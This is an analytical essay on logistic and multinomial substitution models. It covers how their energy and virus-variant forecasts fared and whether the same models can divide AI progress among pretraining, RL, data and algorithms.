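The straight lines now describe each pair of technologies. In Marchetti and Nakicenovic's model, they compare one technology with the whole of the rest of the market. Since the shares must add up to one, the pairwise lines determine all of them:

$$f_i(t) = \frac{f_i(0)\,e^{-c_i t/a}}{\sum_j f_j(0)\,e^{-c_j t/a}}$$

This is the *multinomial logistic* model, which reduces to Fisher and Pry's when there are two technologies. It needs neither a remainder nor a switching rule. Peterka regarded Marchetti's original "first in, first out" rule as a good approximation to a more general law of this kind.

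If the technologies need different amounts of capital per unit, the growth of the whole market also matters, because rapid expansion is harder for the ones that need more. Peterka tested cases in which one of two technologies needed up to twice as much capital as the other. The log odds still stayed close to a straight line between 10% and 90% market share, which may explain why Fisher and Pry's method worked despite differences in capital needs.

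The derivation is attractive mainly because a forecaster could use it to estimate a newcomer's growth rate from its costs, before the newcomer has any market history. Peterka also allowed for differences in quality. If households will pay extra for oil heating because it is more comfortable than coal, the forecaster subtracts that premium from the cost of oil. But Peterka acknowledged that such premiums can be very hard to calculate. A newcomer also needs outside capital to get started, so the forecaster still has to choose when it enters and at what size.

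Spinrad, who thought that Peterka's assumptions fitted only planned economies, derived two alternative models for market economies. Both have equations of the same form as Peterka's, so they also produce S-shaped substitution. But in both, the speed of substitution is proportional to the growth of the industry. If total output is constant, market shares never change, which Spinrad considered unrealistic.

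None of these derivations applies easily to the drivers of AI progress. A developer sells a finished model, so pretraining and RL have no separate prices or profits to finance their growth. A forecaster can still fit the multinomial curve to the shares of pretraining and RL, but only to describe how those shares change.

### Multinomial logistic shares

The multinomial model assumes that each technology has a constant growth advantage or disadvantage against every other. If $g_i$ is the growth rate of technology $i$ and $\bar g$ is the average for the market, weighted by share, then

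$$\frac{df_i}{dt} = f_i\,(g_i-\bar g)$$

This is also known as *replicator dynamics*, a name from evolutionary game theory, where $g_i$ is the fitness of a type within a population. A technology gains share while it grows faster than the average. As faster-growing technologies spread, the average rises, so a technology can gain share for years and then lose it without any change in its own growth rate. A new technology reduces the share of all the others, including those already in decline.

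The difference can be large even when two models agree on the early data. Suppose a forecaster fits the multinomial model to the shares of A, B and C in years 0 and 1.

| | A, year 6 | B, year 6 | C, year 6 | C overtakes B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchetti–Nakicenovic | 3% | 28% | 69% | Year 5 |
| Multinomial logistic | 3% | 71% | 26% | Year 9 |

Much of C's early growth comes from the weakness of A, which has most of the market. The ratio of C's share to A's triples in the first year, while its ratio to B's rises by only 38%. In the multinomial model, C's growth therefore slows once A has shrunk and B is its main rival. In Marchetti and Nakicenovic's model, C's log odds keep rising at the old rate even though B is a stronger competitor than A.

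To compare the two models on real data, a forecaster could plot the log odds of each technology's share and the logarithm of the ratio of shares for each pair, and see which lines are straighter. But the models' predictions differ little until the oldest technology has lost most of its share. In the example, C's share in year 3 is 13% in one model and 9% in the other. If RL is taking share mainly from pretraining, a forecaster may learn little from its growth so far about how it would perform against a third driver.

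Mercure (2013), in *An age structured demographic theory of technological change*, uses a more general version in which each pair of technologies can have its own rate:

$$\frac{df_i}{dt} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f_i f_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij}=-\alpha_{ji}$$

The multinomial model is the special case in which $\alpha_{ij}=g_i-g_j$. With four technologies, it needs three independent rates, whereas the general version needs six. More rates allow a better fit but require more data, and Mercure argues that historical data yield reliable rates only for transitions that have already happened. Mercure instead calculates the rates from how long each technology lasts and how quickly industry can build more of it.

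Mercure also warns that working with shares makes it easy to overlook small competitors. Nakicenovic described cars replacing horses as a substitution between two technologies. Geels, who studies the social history of technologies, objected that electric trams and bicycles influenced the development of cars without taking over the market.

### Generations of a product

Norton and Bass (1987), in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution*, modeled successive generations of high-technology products. They built on an earlier model by Bass, in which some people buy a product on their own initiative and others imitate earlier buyers. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give the equation for $F$, the fraction of eventual buyers who have adopted the product so far:

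$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (1-F)(p+qF)$$

Here $p$ measures independent adoption and $q$ measures imitation. Unlike a logistic curve, this one can start from zero, because some people buy without waiting for anyone else. With two generations, the sales of each are

$$S_1 = b_1F(t_1)\,[1-F(t_2)], \qquad S_2 = F(t_2)\,[b_2+b_1F(t_1)]$$

where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the times since each launch, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the sales that each generation's own new customers would eventually provide, including repeat purchases.

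Suppose $b_1$ is 100 and $b_2$ is 50, and that the first generation has reached 90% of its customers when the second reaches 40%. The first generation sells 54 units and the second sells 56. Of those 56 units, 36 go to people who would otherwise have bought the first generation, and 20 to people who would not have bought it.

The Norton–Bass model therefore forecasts sales as well as shares, but it requires a launch date and an eventual market size for each generation. It also assumes that a new generation can enlarge the market, while Marchetti and Nakicenovic forecast the total separately. In the example, the second generation has a 51% share, but sales of the first have fallen only from 90 to 54. The shares alone don't show how much of the second generation's success came from customers it took from the first rather than customers new to the market.

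## How forecasts from substitution models turned out

These models have their longest forecasting record in world energy. In 1979, Marchetti and Nakicenovic tested whether their model could have forecast world energy use by fitting its curves to data from 1900 to 1920 alone and extending them to 1970. The forecast for natural gas was off by about 7 percentage points after 50 years, and the other curves were closer, despite a depression and a world war in between. They wrote that the energy system behaved as though it were following a set schedule.

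Their forecasts of the real future did much worse. The same family of equations has since worked well for the spread of virus variants.

### World energy after 1979

Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected coal to decline quickly and natural gas to play a large part for the next 50 years. They forecast that nuclear power would supply 6% of the world's energy by 2000, or 10% in a more optimistic case. They expected solar, geothermal and fusion power to remain negligible for 50 years because new sources take a long time to spread.

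*Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008) compared Marchetti's forecasts for the three fossil fuels with their actual shares at the end of the twentieth century. The table's 2025 figures come from DB2, a Motley Fool forum user who took them from the Energy Institute's annual *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026).

| Source | Forecast for about 2000 | Actual, about 2000 | Actual, 2025 |
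|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | 37% | 33% |
| Natural gas | 52% | 25% | 25% |
| Coal | 10% | 25% | 28% |
| Nuclear | 6–10% | about 6% (estimate) | 5% |

The largest error was for gas. Its forecast share was twice its actual share, which is no higher today. Marchetti (1989), in *How to Solve the CO2 Problem Without Tears*, still expected gas to dominate for another 50 years and to produce half of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels by 2010. In 2025, gas supplied 29% of fossil energy. Its share of emissions was even lower, because gas emits less carbon dioxide per unit of energy than coal or oil.

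Coal recovered instead of fading. It was the largest source of growth in world energy supply between 1996 and 2005, as China industrialised, according to the think tank Ember's summary of the *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). In 2025 coal use reached a record 166 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), out of a world total of just over 600.

Some of the national forecasts were stranger, with oil virtually disappearing as a primary energy source in West Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium by about 2000. Marchetti and Nakicenovic wondered what cars would run on. European refineries were still processing 15 million barrels of oil a day in 1998.

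The nuclear forecast looks accurate, but only for 2000. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025*, report that fossil fuels' share of world energy fell to 91% in 1986 and that clean sources gained little more share until the past decade. That leaves about 9% for non-fossil sources in 2000. Hydro has about 3% today, so nuclear probably had around 6% in 2000. By the same reasoning, nuclear was already near 6% in 1986, about twice what a logistic curve from 2% in 1977 to 6% in 2000 would give. Nuclear's share then stalled, and the curve rose to match it by 2000. Extended to 2025, the same curve reaches 18%, but nuclear's actual share was 5%.

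Marchetti and Nakicenovic were roughly right about solar's share of the world's energy but assumed it would grow too slowly. Solar panels supplied 8.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, or about 1.7% of total energy. They were also the largest contributor to growth in energy supply that year, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. Solar output grew 30% in 2025, while total energy supply grew 1.7%. At that pace, solar would go from 1% of the market to 50% in 19 years, not the 100 that Marchetti and Nakicenovic assumed. One year's growth is a poor guide to the next two decades, but solar could slow down a great deal and still reach 50% in far less than 100 years.

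All these shares depend on how statisticians count *primary energy*, the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion into useful forms. The Energy Institute now counts the heat content of coal, oil, gas and nuclear fuel, but only the electricity from wind, solar and hydro plants. Until 2024, the Review used a *substitution method*, which credited wind, solar and hydro with the fuel that a fossil plant would have burned to make the same electricity. Marchetti and Nakicenovic similarly counted each unit of nuclear electricity as about three units of primary energy. Coal and gas both count as fuel under all of these methods, so the choice of method can't explain why coal's share ended up so far above its forecast and gas's so far below.

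### How the pattern broke

Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, added data up to 2017 to Marchetti's graph and found that coal and gas began to depart from their fitted lines in the mid-1960s. This was before Marchetti and Nakicenovic extended the lines, using data that ran to 1974, but they thought the fit looked perfect.

According to Modis, Stewart was the first to point out the flattening, in 1989. In 2000 the energy researcher Smil argued that the world had moved from substitution to "largely stable energy shares". The possible causes he listed included the revival of coal, the troubles of nuclear power, the collapse of the Soviet Union and China's surprising gains in efficiency. Devezas and colleagues dated the break to the mid-1980s.

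The oil shocks of the 1970s are another possible cause. Marchetti and Nakicenovic doubted that higher prices would change the rates of substitution, because earlier price changes had not. The Energy Institute reports that growth in oil use slowed from 7.8% a year before 1973 to 2.2% after, and that oil use took ten years to regain its 1979 level. A slump in oil alone should have lowered its share of the market, but that share was 12 percentage points higher in 2000 than Marchetti had forecast. The larger failure was therefore among oil's rivals. Gas did not take over the market, and coal's share rose again, which the model rules out for any technology in decline.

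Supporters of the method generally expected the deviations to be "soon reabsorbed", in Modis's words, and researchers at Marchetti's institute were still using the unchanged model in 2002. They had some reason for this expectation, because world energy had returned to its earlier trend lines after the Second World War. But a prediction that the data will return to the curve cannot be proved wrong unless it includes a date. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, describes a partial remedy in which forecasters set in advance how far the data may stray. On that view, a rise above the curve is "natural" if the curve later reaches the same level. Coal's 25% share in 2000 would not qualify, because its curve was falling and would never return to 25%.

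### Regrouping the competitors

Other researchers accepted that the forecasts had failed and tried to keep the model by redefining the competitors. Devezas and colleagues combined oil and gas into one source, since the two have similar origins and often the same producers, and added energy efficiency as a competitor to fuel. For example, if a fuel supplies 45% of the world's energy and the economy now produces 1.5 times as much per unit of energy as it did in the base year, they divide 45% by 1.5, which leaves the fuel with 30%, and credit efficiency with the other 15%.

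With this change, the data again looked like a series of substitutions. But nobody can directly measure the energy that efficiency saved, so its share depends on the choice of base year and on estimates of world economic output. Devezas and colleagues also fitted their curves partly to official projections up to 2020, and did not specify which mix of nuclear and renewables would come next.

Modis instead paired coal with oil, and natural gas with hydro. From 1965 on, both pairs followed nearly straight lines on the log-odds scale. Renewables (wind, solar, geothermal, biomass and waste) rose along a third line, and nuclear made up the remainder. Modis argued that coal and oil belong together because they pollute the most and growing environmental awareness works against both. He considered the similarities between oil and gas a secondary, technical matter.

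Regrouping coal and oil as one competitor can correct a flaw in the model if both are losing share for the same reason. But there are 203 ways to group six energy sources, including keeping them all separate and combining them all, and some will give fairly straight lines by chance, particularly when the errors in two sources cancel. A share that hardly changes also gives a straight line, and a good fit to such a flat line is not evidence of substitution. For example, Modis forecast that coal's share of the coal-and-oil pair would go from 47% in 2018 to 49% in 2050.

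Only forecasts made after the forecaster has fixed a grouping can provide evidence for it. Modis kept his grouping for about three years. *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (Modis, 2024) used data up to 2020 and treated gas and hydro as separate competitors again. The forecast for renewables in 2050 rose from 5.4% to 28%. Modis attributed the new results to restated data from BP, which published the Review at the time. If the competitors can change whenever the lines bend, no outcome counts against the general model, although each version still makes checkable predictions.

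### Modis's forecasts for 2025

Both versions included forecasts for 2025, made when the Review still used the substitution method. For a fair comparison, the last column estimates the 2025 figures by the same method. It assumes that a fossil plant turns 40% of its fuel into electricity, so wind and solar output of about 20 exajoules counts as 50.

| | Forecast, data to 2017 | Forecast, data to 2020 | Actual, current method | Actual, substitution method (estimate) |
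|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and oil | 61% | 54% | 61% | 56% |
| Natural gas | 25% | 26% | 25% | 23% |
| Hydro | 8% | 7% | 3% | 7% |
| Nuclear | 4% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Renewables | 1.6% | 10% | 6% | 10% |

The earlier forecast for renewables was far too low by either method, but much of the error was probably in the starting data. The earlier paper put renewables at 1.1% in 2018, and the later one put them at 7% in 2022, a jump far larger than the growth in either forecast. The two papers must have used considerably different data, so the error is weak evidence about the logistic curve itself.

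The later forecast was within about 3 percentage points for every source, but the shares had little time to change. A forecast of no change from Modis's 2022 figures would have had about the same total error. It would have been 3 points too low on renewables and slightly closer on fossil fuels.

Modis did better at forecasting competition among renewables. Using data from 2012 to 2020, he forecast that solar would overtake wind after 2024, and that in 2025 solar would supply 26 exajoules and wind 24. Solar passed wind in electricity generation for the first time in 2025, which a forecast of no change would have missed. By the substitution method, solar supplied roughly 25 exajoules that year and wind roughly 24.

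The earlier paper also forecast that US crude oil production would fall from 4,257 million barrels in 2018 to 2,900 million in 2025, or 7.9 million barrels a day. The Energy Institute reports US oil production of 21.1 million barrels a day in 2025. That total includes natural gas liquids, but crude is well over half of it. The forecast was therefore too low, since it would be right only if crude were 38% of the total.

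This was a forecast of an amount, so Modis had to estimate a ceiling as well as a growth rate. He fitted a logistic curve to the cumulative output of oil from fracking, which breaks up rock with high-pressure fluid to release the oil. He estimated that output had reached only 30% of its eventual total. The curve showed fracking past its peak by 2025, and he gave the ceiling an uncertainty of only ±30%.

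### Forecasting virus variants

Epidemiologists use the same mathematics on a much shorter timescale. The virus that causes COVID-19 keeps producing new variants, and each one's share of infections rises or falls as it competes with the others. *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency* (Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford, 2024) tested forecasts for 2022, when several sub-lineages of the Omicron variant, including BA.2, BA.5 and BQ.1, spread rapidly around the world. Its simplest model was the multinomial logistic, fitted to counts of sequenced virus samples.

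For eight countries, they reconstructed the data available to a forecaster on the 1st and 15th of each month. Laboratories report many samples late, so even the current shares are partly a forecast. They fitted the model to the previous 90 days, projected each variant's share 30 days ahead, and compared the projection with the share in the later, complete data. The baseline was a naive forecast that kept each share at its average over the latest seven days with data.

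The table gives the errors at 30 days in percentage points.

| Country | Median error, model | Median error, naive | Mean error, model | Mean error, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 13.1 |
| United Kingdom | 0.7 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 13.9 |
| Australia | 1.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 15.9 |
| Japan | 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 17.5 |
| South Africa | 1.6 | 15.8 | 7.0 | 21.4 |
| Brazil | 1.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 26.8 |
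| Vietnam | 1.1 | 32.1 | 11.6 | 33.2 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 1.9 | 23.5 | 12.0 | 38.6 |

The model's mean error was less than half that of the naive forecast in every country. The medians are much lower than the means because most forecasts were almost exact and a few were badly wrong. Many of the accurate forecasts were presumably easy, such as those for a variant that had almost died out and stayed that way. The mean is therefore a better measure of how the model performs during a takeover. The naive forecast is easy to beat in countries where the latest data may be weeks old.

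The simple model did about as well as three more complex ones, two of which also used case counts. The amount of data mattered more than the choice of model. In tests on British and Danish samples, 1,000 sequences a week were enough, and 200 were nearly enough.

The model was weakest when a variant had just appeared. Its estimates of the variant's advantage swung sharply for the first one to three weeks, just as a line fitted to a technology's first few market shares would. Abousamra and colleagues reduced the problem by pooling data across countries, so that a variant's growth in one country informed the estimate for another. This helped most in Vietnam and in Trinidad and Tobago, where samples were scarce.

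### The choice of curve

All these forecasts use the logistic curve, but there are many other S-curves. In 1998 Meade and Islam sorted them into symmetric, asymmetric and flexible types according to their shape around the steepest point, a scheme that *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) also uses. The logistic is symmetric, while the other common choice, the Gompertz curve, is asymmetric and levels off more slowly. Marchetti and Nakicenovic knew of the Gompertz curve but preferred the logistic because its parameters are easier to interpret and estimate, which are good practical reasons but have no bearing on which curve forecasts better.

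The choice can matter more than errors in the data. A Gompertz curve replaces the constant growth of the odds with a constant yearly percentage fall in $-\ln f$. For the earlier example of a technology that went from 2% of its market to 10% in two years, the two curves give these waits:

| Curve | Wait from 10% to 50% | Wait from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.6 years | 5.2 years |
| Gompertz | 4.5 years | 11.6 years |

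As with the power law, two readings are too few to show which curve is right, and a forecaster who reports only the logistic result omits this uncertainty.

### When the forecasts worked

The energy forecasts looked 20 years or more ahead and the variant forecasts only 30 days, but energy sources also replace one another far more slowly than variants do. On Marchetti and Nakicenovic's 100-year schedule, the 21 years from 1979 to 2000 cover about a fifth of a new source's rise. Several variants spread in 2022 alone, so 30 days may have been at least as large a share of a variant's rise.

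The energy forecasts were harder because so much else could change in 21 years. Governments rethought nuclear power, the Soviet Union collapsed and China industrialised. Modis regards the logistic curve as a natural law that already takes the usual run of such events into account. Berkeley Lab's *EETD energy forecasting*, which summarises a review of long-range energy forecasts, warns against assuming "fixed laws of human behavior", especially when looking many decades ahead, and the energy record supports that warning.

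Frequent data also help, because they reveal mistakes early. Abousamra and colleagues could update their forecasts every two weeks and score each one soon after its 30-day period ended. Energy statistics are annual, and more than 20 years passed between the first deviations and Stewart's remarks about them. Estimates of RL's share of compute are even less regular.

The competitors in a substitution model also have to be competing for the same thing. Variants compete for the same hosts, and Abousamra and colleagues assigned each sample to one variant, so when one variant's share rose, the combined share of the others fell. Energy sources compete only in part. Oil mainly fuels transport, and gas is widely used for heating, so neither can easily take the other's whole market. Solar and wind both supply electricity to the same grids, and Modis's most accurate forecast was of the competition between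 them.

Even between direct rivals, the advantage may soon change. In 2025 US gas prices rose by 50%, power companies switched from gas to coal, and American coal use grew by 10%. A virus variant's advantage can also change as the virus evolves. One model that Abousamra and colleagues tested allowed for this. Its central forecasts were no more accurate overall than the simple model's, but its uncertainty ranges contained the true share more often.

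## What a driver's share of AI progress could mean

A forecaster first has to decide what to count when measuring a driver's share, because pretraining, RL and the other drivers all contribute to the same model. The main candidates are training compute, developers' research spending, use of the finished models, and capability gains. For virus variants, epidemiologists could assign each sample to one variant and count the samples.

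A substitution model needs shares that are never negative and add up to 100%, so that one share can grow only if another shrinks. It also needs several years of observations.

| What the forecaster divides | Do the parts add up? | Can a part be negative? | Does one driver's gain displace another's? | Can outsiders observe it over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | No | Within a fixed budget | Only in scattered figures |
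| Research spending | Yes, once shared costs are split | No | Within a fixed budget | Hardly |
| Use (tokens or users) | For models, but not for drivers | No | Between models | Partly |
| Capability gained | Only under an agreed rule | Yes | Not necessarily | Only through experiments or estimates |

### Compute, spending and use

Training compute is the easiest of these to divide, because each operation in a training run belongs to one stage. If the budget is fixed, using more compute for RL leaves less for pretraining. But budgets have been growing, so both can rise.

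Measuring a driver's share by training compute leaves out much of what drives progress. Better data and better algorithms account for little compute of their own. Inference scaling happens after training, so a forecaster who wants to include it has to divide all compute, not just training compute. Compute is also an input, so a driver's share of it can differ from the driver's share of the improvement. For example, a developer could put half its compute into RL and get a tenth of its improvement that way.

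Research spending would cover data and algorithms too, since it includes salaries, purchased data and failed experiments. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking inputs such as investment, along with usage and economic impact. These figures arrive later than benchmark scores and are harder to collect, but the post argues that they generally mean more. They are also hard to divide by driver, since the same engineers may work on both pretraining and RL. A cheap idea can be worth more than an expensive one, so spending mainly shows what developers expected to work.

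A driver's share of use is the closest measure to the markets that Fisher and Pry studied, because customers do switch from one model to another. But the share depends on whether it is counted in users or tokens. Suppose 20% of users choose a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of intermediate steps, and each of them consumes ten times as many tokens as other users. The reasoning model then accounts for 71% of tokens. A bigger problem is that customers choose between models, not drivers. A model trained with RL has also been through pretraining, so each token it produces depends on both.

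The remaining possibility is a share of capability, which is what people usually mean when they ask whether RL has overtaken pretraining, but capability is also the hardest to divide among drivers.

### Dividing a change instead of a level

A market share is a fraction of a level, such as all the soap and detergent sold in a year, whereas a driver's share of AI progress is a fraction of a change, the improvement between two dates. The two kinds of share can behave very differently, even for compute.

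In all three compute histories from the first section, RL catches up with pretraining at year 3.2. The table gives RL's share of the *growth* in compute at that moment.

| RL compute, per year | Pretraining compute, per year | RL's share of the level | RL's share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows eightfold | Grows fourfold | 50% | 60% |
| Doubles | Stays flat | 50% | 100% |
| Stays flat | Halves | 50% | 0% (of a decline) |

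If both are growing, the share of growth also follows a logistic curve. Let RL compute $N$ grow at the rate $g$ and pretraining compute $M$ at the rate $h$. RL's odds in the growth of the total are

$$\frac{gN}{hM} = \frac{g}{h}\cdot\frac{N}{M}$$

The log odds therefore rise at the same rate as before but are higher by $\ln(g/h)$. In the first history, RL becomes the largest source of growth about seven months before it has half the compute. If pretraining stays flat, RL accounts for all the growth from the first day, so there is no curve to fit.

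A handoff concerns shares of a change, whereas the evidence for logistic substitution comes almost entirely from shares of a level.

A forecaster could try to turn progress into a level by adding up each driver's contributions since some starting date, but the result would depend on the date chosen. Starting in 2018 would give pretraining a lead of several years, while starting in late 2024 would make RL a large driver from the beginning.

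### Attribution and the Shapley value

Attribution means dividing an observed improvement among the drivers that produced it. The obvious method is to remove one driver at a time and see how much of the improvement disappears. This works if the drivers act separately, but not if one depends on another.

In an invented example, pretraining alone raises a model's score from 0 to 60 points, and adding RL raises it to 80. RL alone achieves nothing, because an untrained model produces random tokens and never completes a task that a grader could reward. Removing RL therefore lowers the score by 20 points, and removing pretraining lowers it by 80. These two losses add up to 100 points, which is more than the total improvement of 80.

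The *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory, always produces parts that add up. It imagines introducing the drivers in every possible order and averages what each one adds when its turn comes. With two drivers, A and B, the value for A is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\,[v(A)-v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12\,[v(AB)-v(B)]$$

where $v$ is the score with the drivers in brackets and $\varnothing$ means neither. RL adds 0 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes last, so its Shapley value is 10 points, or 12.5% of the improvement. Pretraining gets the other 70.

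The Shapley value's answer is debatable. No developer could have started with RL, so a forecaster might consider only the order in which pretraining comes first, which gives RL a 25% share. The Shapley value guarantees consistent arithmetic, but whether to average over impossible orders is a matter of convention.

The method also requires results for combinations of drivers that perhaps nobody has tried. Two drivers have four combinations, counting the one with neither, and five have 32. Researchers have to train a model for each combination or estimate how that model would have performed.

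### Model recipes against data

An experiment published in September 2026 measured such combinations for two drivers of pretraining progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers collected a publicly known model recipe, which covers the model's design and how to train it, and a public text corpus. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. The researchers trained small models from scratch on combinations of recipe and corpus, using between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP per model.

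They could not compare the models by how well each predicted text, because the text differed. Instead they used ten relatively easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice, and calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or corpus needed to match an older one's score. At each budget, they chose the model size that made the best use of the compute.

Better recipes alone improved efficiency by 1.24× a year and better data alone by 1.51×. Together they improved it by 1.57× a year, well below the 1.87× that multiplying the separate gains would give. Over six years, the combined gain is about 15× instead of 44×.

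Efficiency gains multiply, so their logarithms add. It therefore makes sense to divide the logarithm of the joint gain between recipes and data. The share for recipes is $\ln 1.24/\ln 1.57$, or 48%, if they are counted first, but only $\ln(1.57/1.51)/\ln 1.57$, or about 9%, if data is counted first.

| Order | Recipes' share | Data's share |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes first | 48% | 52% |
| Data first | 9% | 91% |
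| Shapley value | 28% | 72% |

Data contributes more than recipes every time, but recipes' share varies more than fivefold. The researchers' headline comparison used another measure, the ratio of the two multipliers. They reported gains over the whole period of 12× from data and 3.7× from recipes, and described the gain from data as 3.24 times as large. In logarithms, it is only 1.9 times as large.

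The researchers compared all 49 pairs of recipe and corpus at a single budget of about 3 × 10^18 FLOP and concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. A formula that gave each recipe and each corpus a fixed number of points explained 88% of the variation in scores. The rest came from interactions and noise, and the researchers could not separate the two because they had trained each pair only once.

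This finding is compatible with the efficiency figures because improvements can add up neatly in test points even if their compute savings don't multiply that way. For attribution by efficiency, the interaction is too large to ignore. If the savings had been independent, recipes would have had a 34% share in any order. The shortfall is also larger than the reported error ranges, since multiplying the low ends for recipes and data gives 1.73×, which is above the 1.65× high end for the joint gain. However, the researchers warned that the true uncertainty about recipes is greater because they could do only limited tuning on each one.

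The result may not hold for the largest models, which developers train with about ten million times as much compute. A small model has little capacity to spare, so it benefits more from carefully filtered text. Many recipe changes mainly keep very large training runs stable, so their benefit hardly shows up in an experiment on small models. Most of the corpora were also subsets of the same collection of web pages, and the researchers did not test synthetic data.

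The choice of benchmarks also affected the results. The Pile, a varied corpus that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than the much simpler OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks mostly test knowledge of ordinary English prose. The Pile might have done better on coding benchmarks.

Even if these limits turn out not to matter, the 28% is only recipes' share of the gain in pretraining efficiency. It excludes compute growth and everything after pretraining.

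### What other decompositions divide

An older study, from before reasoning models, set scaling against algorithms. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation for the error $L$ in predicting text:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of adjustable connections in the model, $D$ is the number of training tokens, $Y$ is the year, and the other letters are constants. Larger models and datasets shrink the fractions, and better algorithms shrink them further each year. Because the two effects multiply, the benefit of a better algorithm depends on how large the model already is. Ho and colleagues therefore used Shapley values.

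The table combines their figures into two groups. RNNs and LSTMs are older designs that process text in sequence. Transformers, which replaced them, are the basis of GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gopher.

| Comparison | Larger models and datasets | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
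| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher | 87% | 13% |

The share of algorithms falls in these figures because compute grew faster. The decline looks like the steady takeover by scaling that a substitution model needs, but it doesn't show that algorithmic progress was slowing, since the equation assumes a constant rate of improvement. Choosing Gopher instead of GPT-3 as the end point also nearly doubles the share of algorithms. Ho and colleagues warned that they could not tell better use of data from better data, so "algorithms" in their figures includes some of what the 2026 experiment counted as data.

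In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) divided up the variation in scores among 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute explained 32% of the variation, and 47% remained unexplained after they had accounted for compute, release date and developer.

These are shares of the variation between models, not of progress over time. Two models released on the same day that used very different amounts of compute add to the variation that compute explains, although no progress took place between them. The most compute-intensive models in the data used over a thousand times as much compute as the least intensive, so it is unsurprising that compute explains a lot of the variation.

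Mertens and colleagues also divided into parts the actual improvement from Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. They worked in log odds of the score, and the last column gives each part as a share of the total.

| Source of improvement | Change in log odds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 | 116% |
| Algorithmic progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | 28% |
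| The developer's own techniques | +0.3 | 12% |
| Effects specific to the model | −1.3 | −52% |
| Total | +2.5 | 100% |

(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The negative figure means that GPT-4.5 scored lower than its compute, date and developer would predict. Some of the shortfall may come from an error in the compute figure, which is an outside estimate. A substitution model cannot use a share of 116% or −52%, because it takes the logarithm of the share's odds, which are negative in both cases.

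The study left out reasoning models because it had no data on the compute they use when answering. Like Ho and colleagues' study, it therefore provides little evidence about RL.

Both studies treat compute and algorithms as separate sources of improvement. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) questioned this by training small transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so some of the gain credited to the algorithm appears only when developers add compute.

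Their results, extended to 2023 compute budgets, imply a total efficiency gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. In logarithmic terms, 88% of that gain comes from two changes whose value depends on scale: the move to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. The total is uncertain because it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. Changing the measured difference in scaling between LSTMs and transformers by up to a quarter in either direction gives totals from about 500× to 36,000×.

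The share attributed to algorithms also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of transformers that share one modern design and use more compute each year. The models' efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, algorithms account for 26% of the growth in effective compute by the first comparison and none by the second.

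Like the 2026 experiment, they also found that improvements overlap. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7× advantage over the LSTM at small scale, but the measured advantage was 7.9×. Their explanation is that an older component can do more harm in a system built for its successor than it did in its own time, like a Model T engine in a modern car. Removing one component at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

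### The choice of scale

Suppose that pretraining raises a model's score on a test from 50% to 90%, and RL then raises it to 99%. RL has contributed 9 of the 49 percentage points, or 18% of the improvement. In log odds, pretraining added 2.2 and RL added 2.4, so RL contributed 52%, more than pretraining. Both scales are valid, but percentage points measure how many more questions the model gets right, while log odds give more weight to cutting the last few errors.

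Ho and colleagues' results show a similar effect. They estimated that algorithms contributed as much from 2014 to 2023 as 22,000 times more compute would have, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 42% of the combined gain. In their Shapley analysis, which measured how well models predict text, algorithms accounted for only 19% of the improvement from the 2012 RNN to GPT-3. The two percentages cover slightly different periods, but they also use different scales.

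Dividing an improvement into shares requires measuring its size. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure can do this. A useful scale would need equal units, like the degrees on a thermometer. Benchmark scores usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

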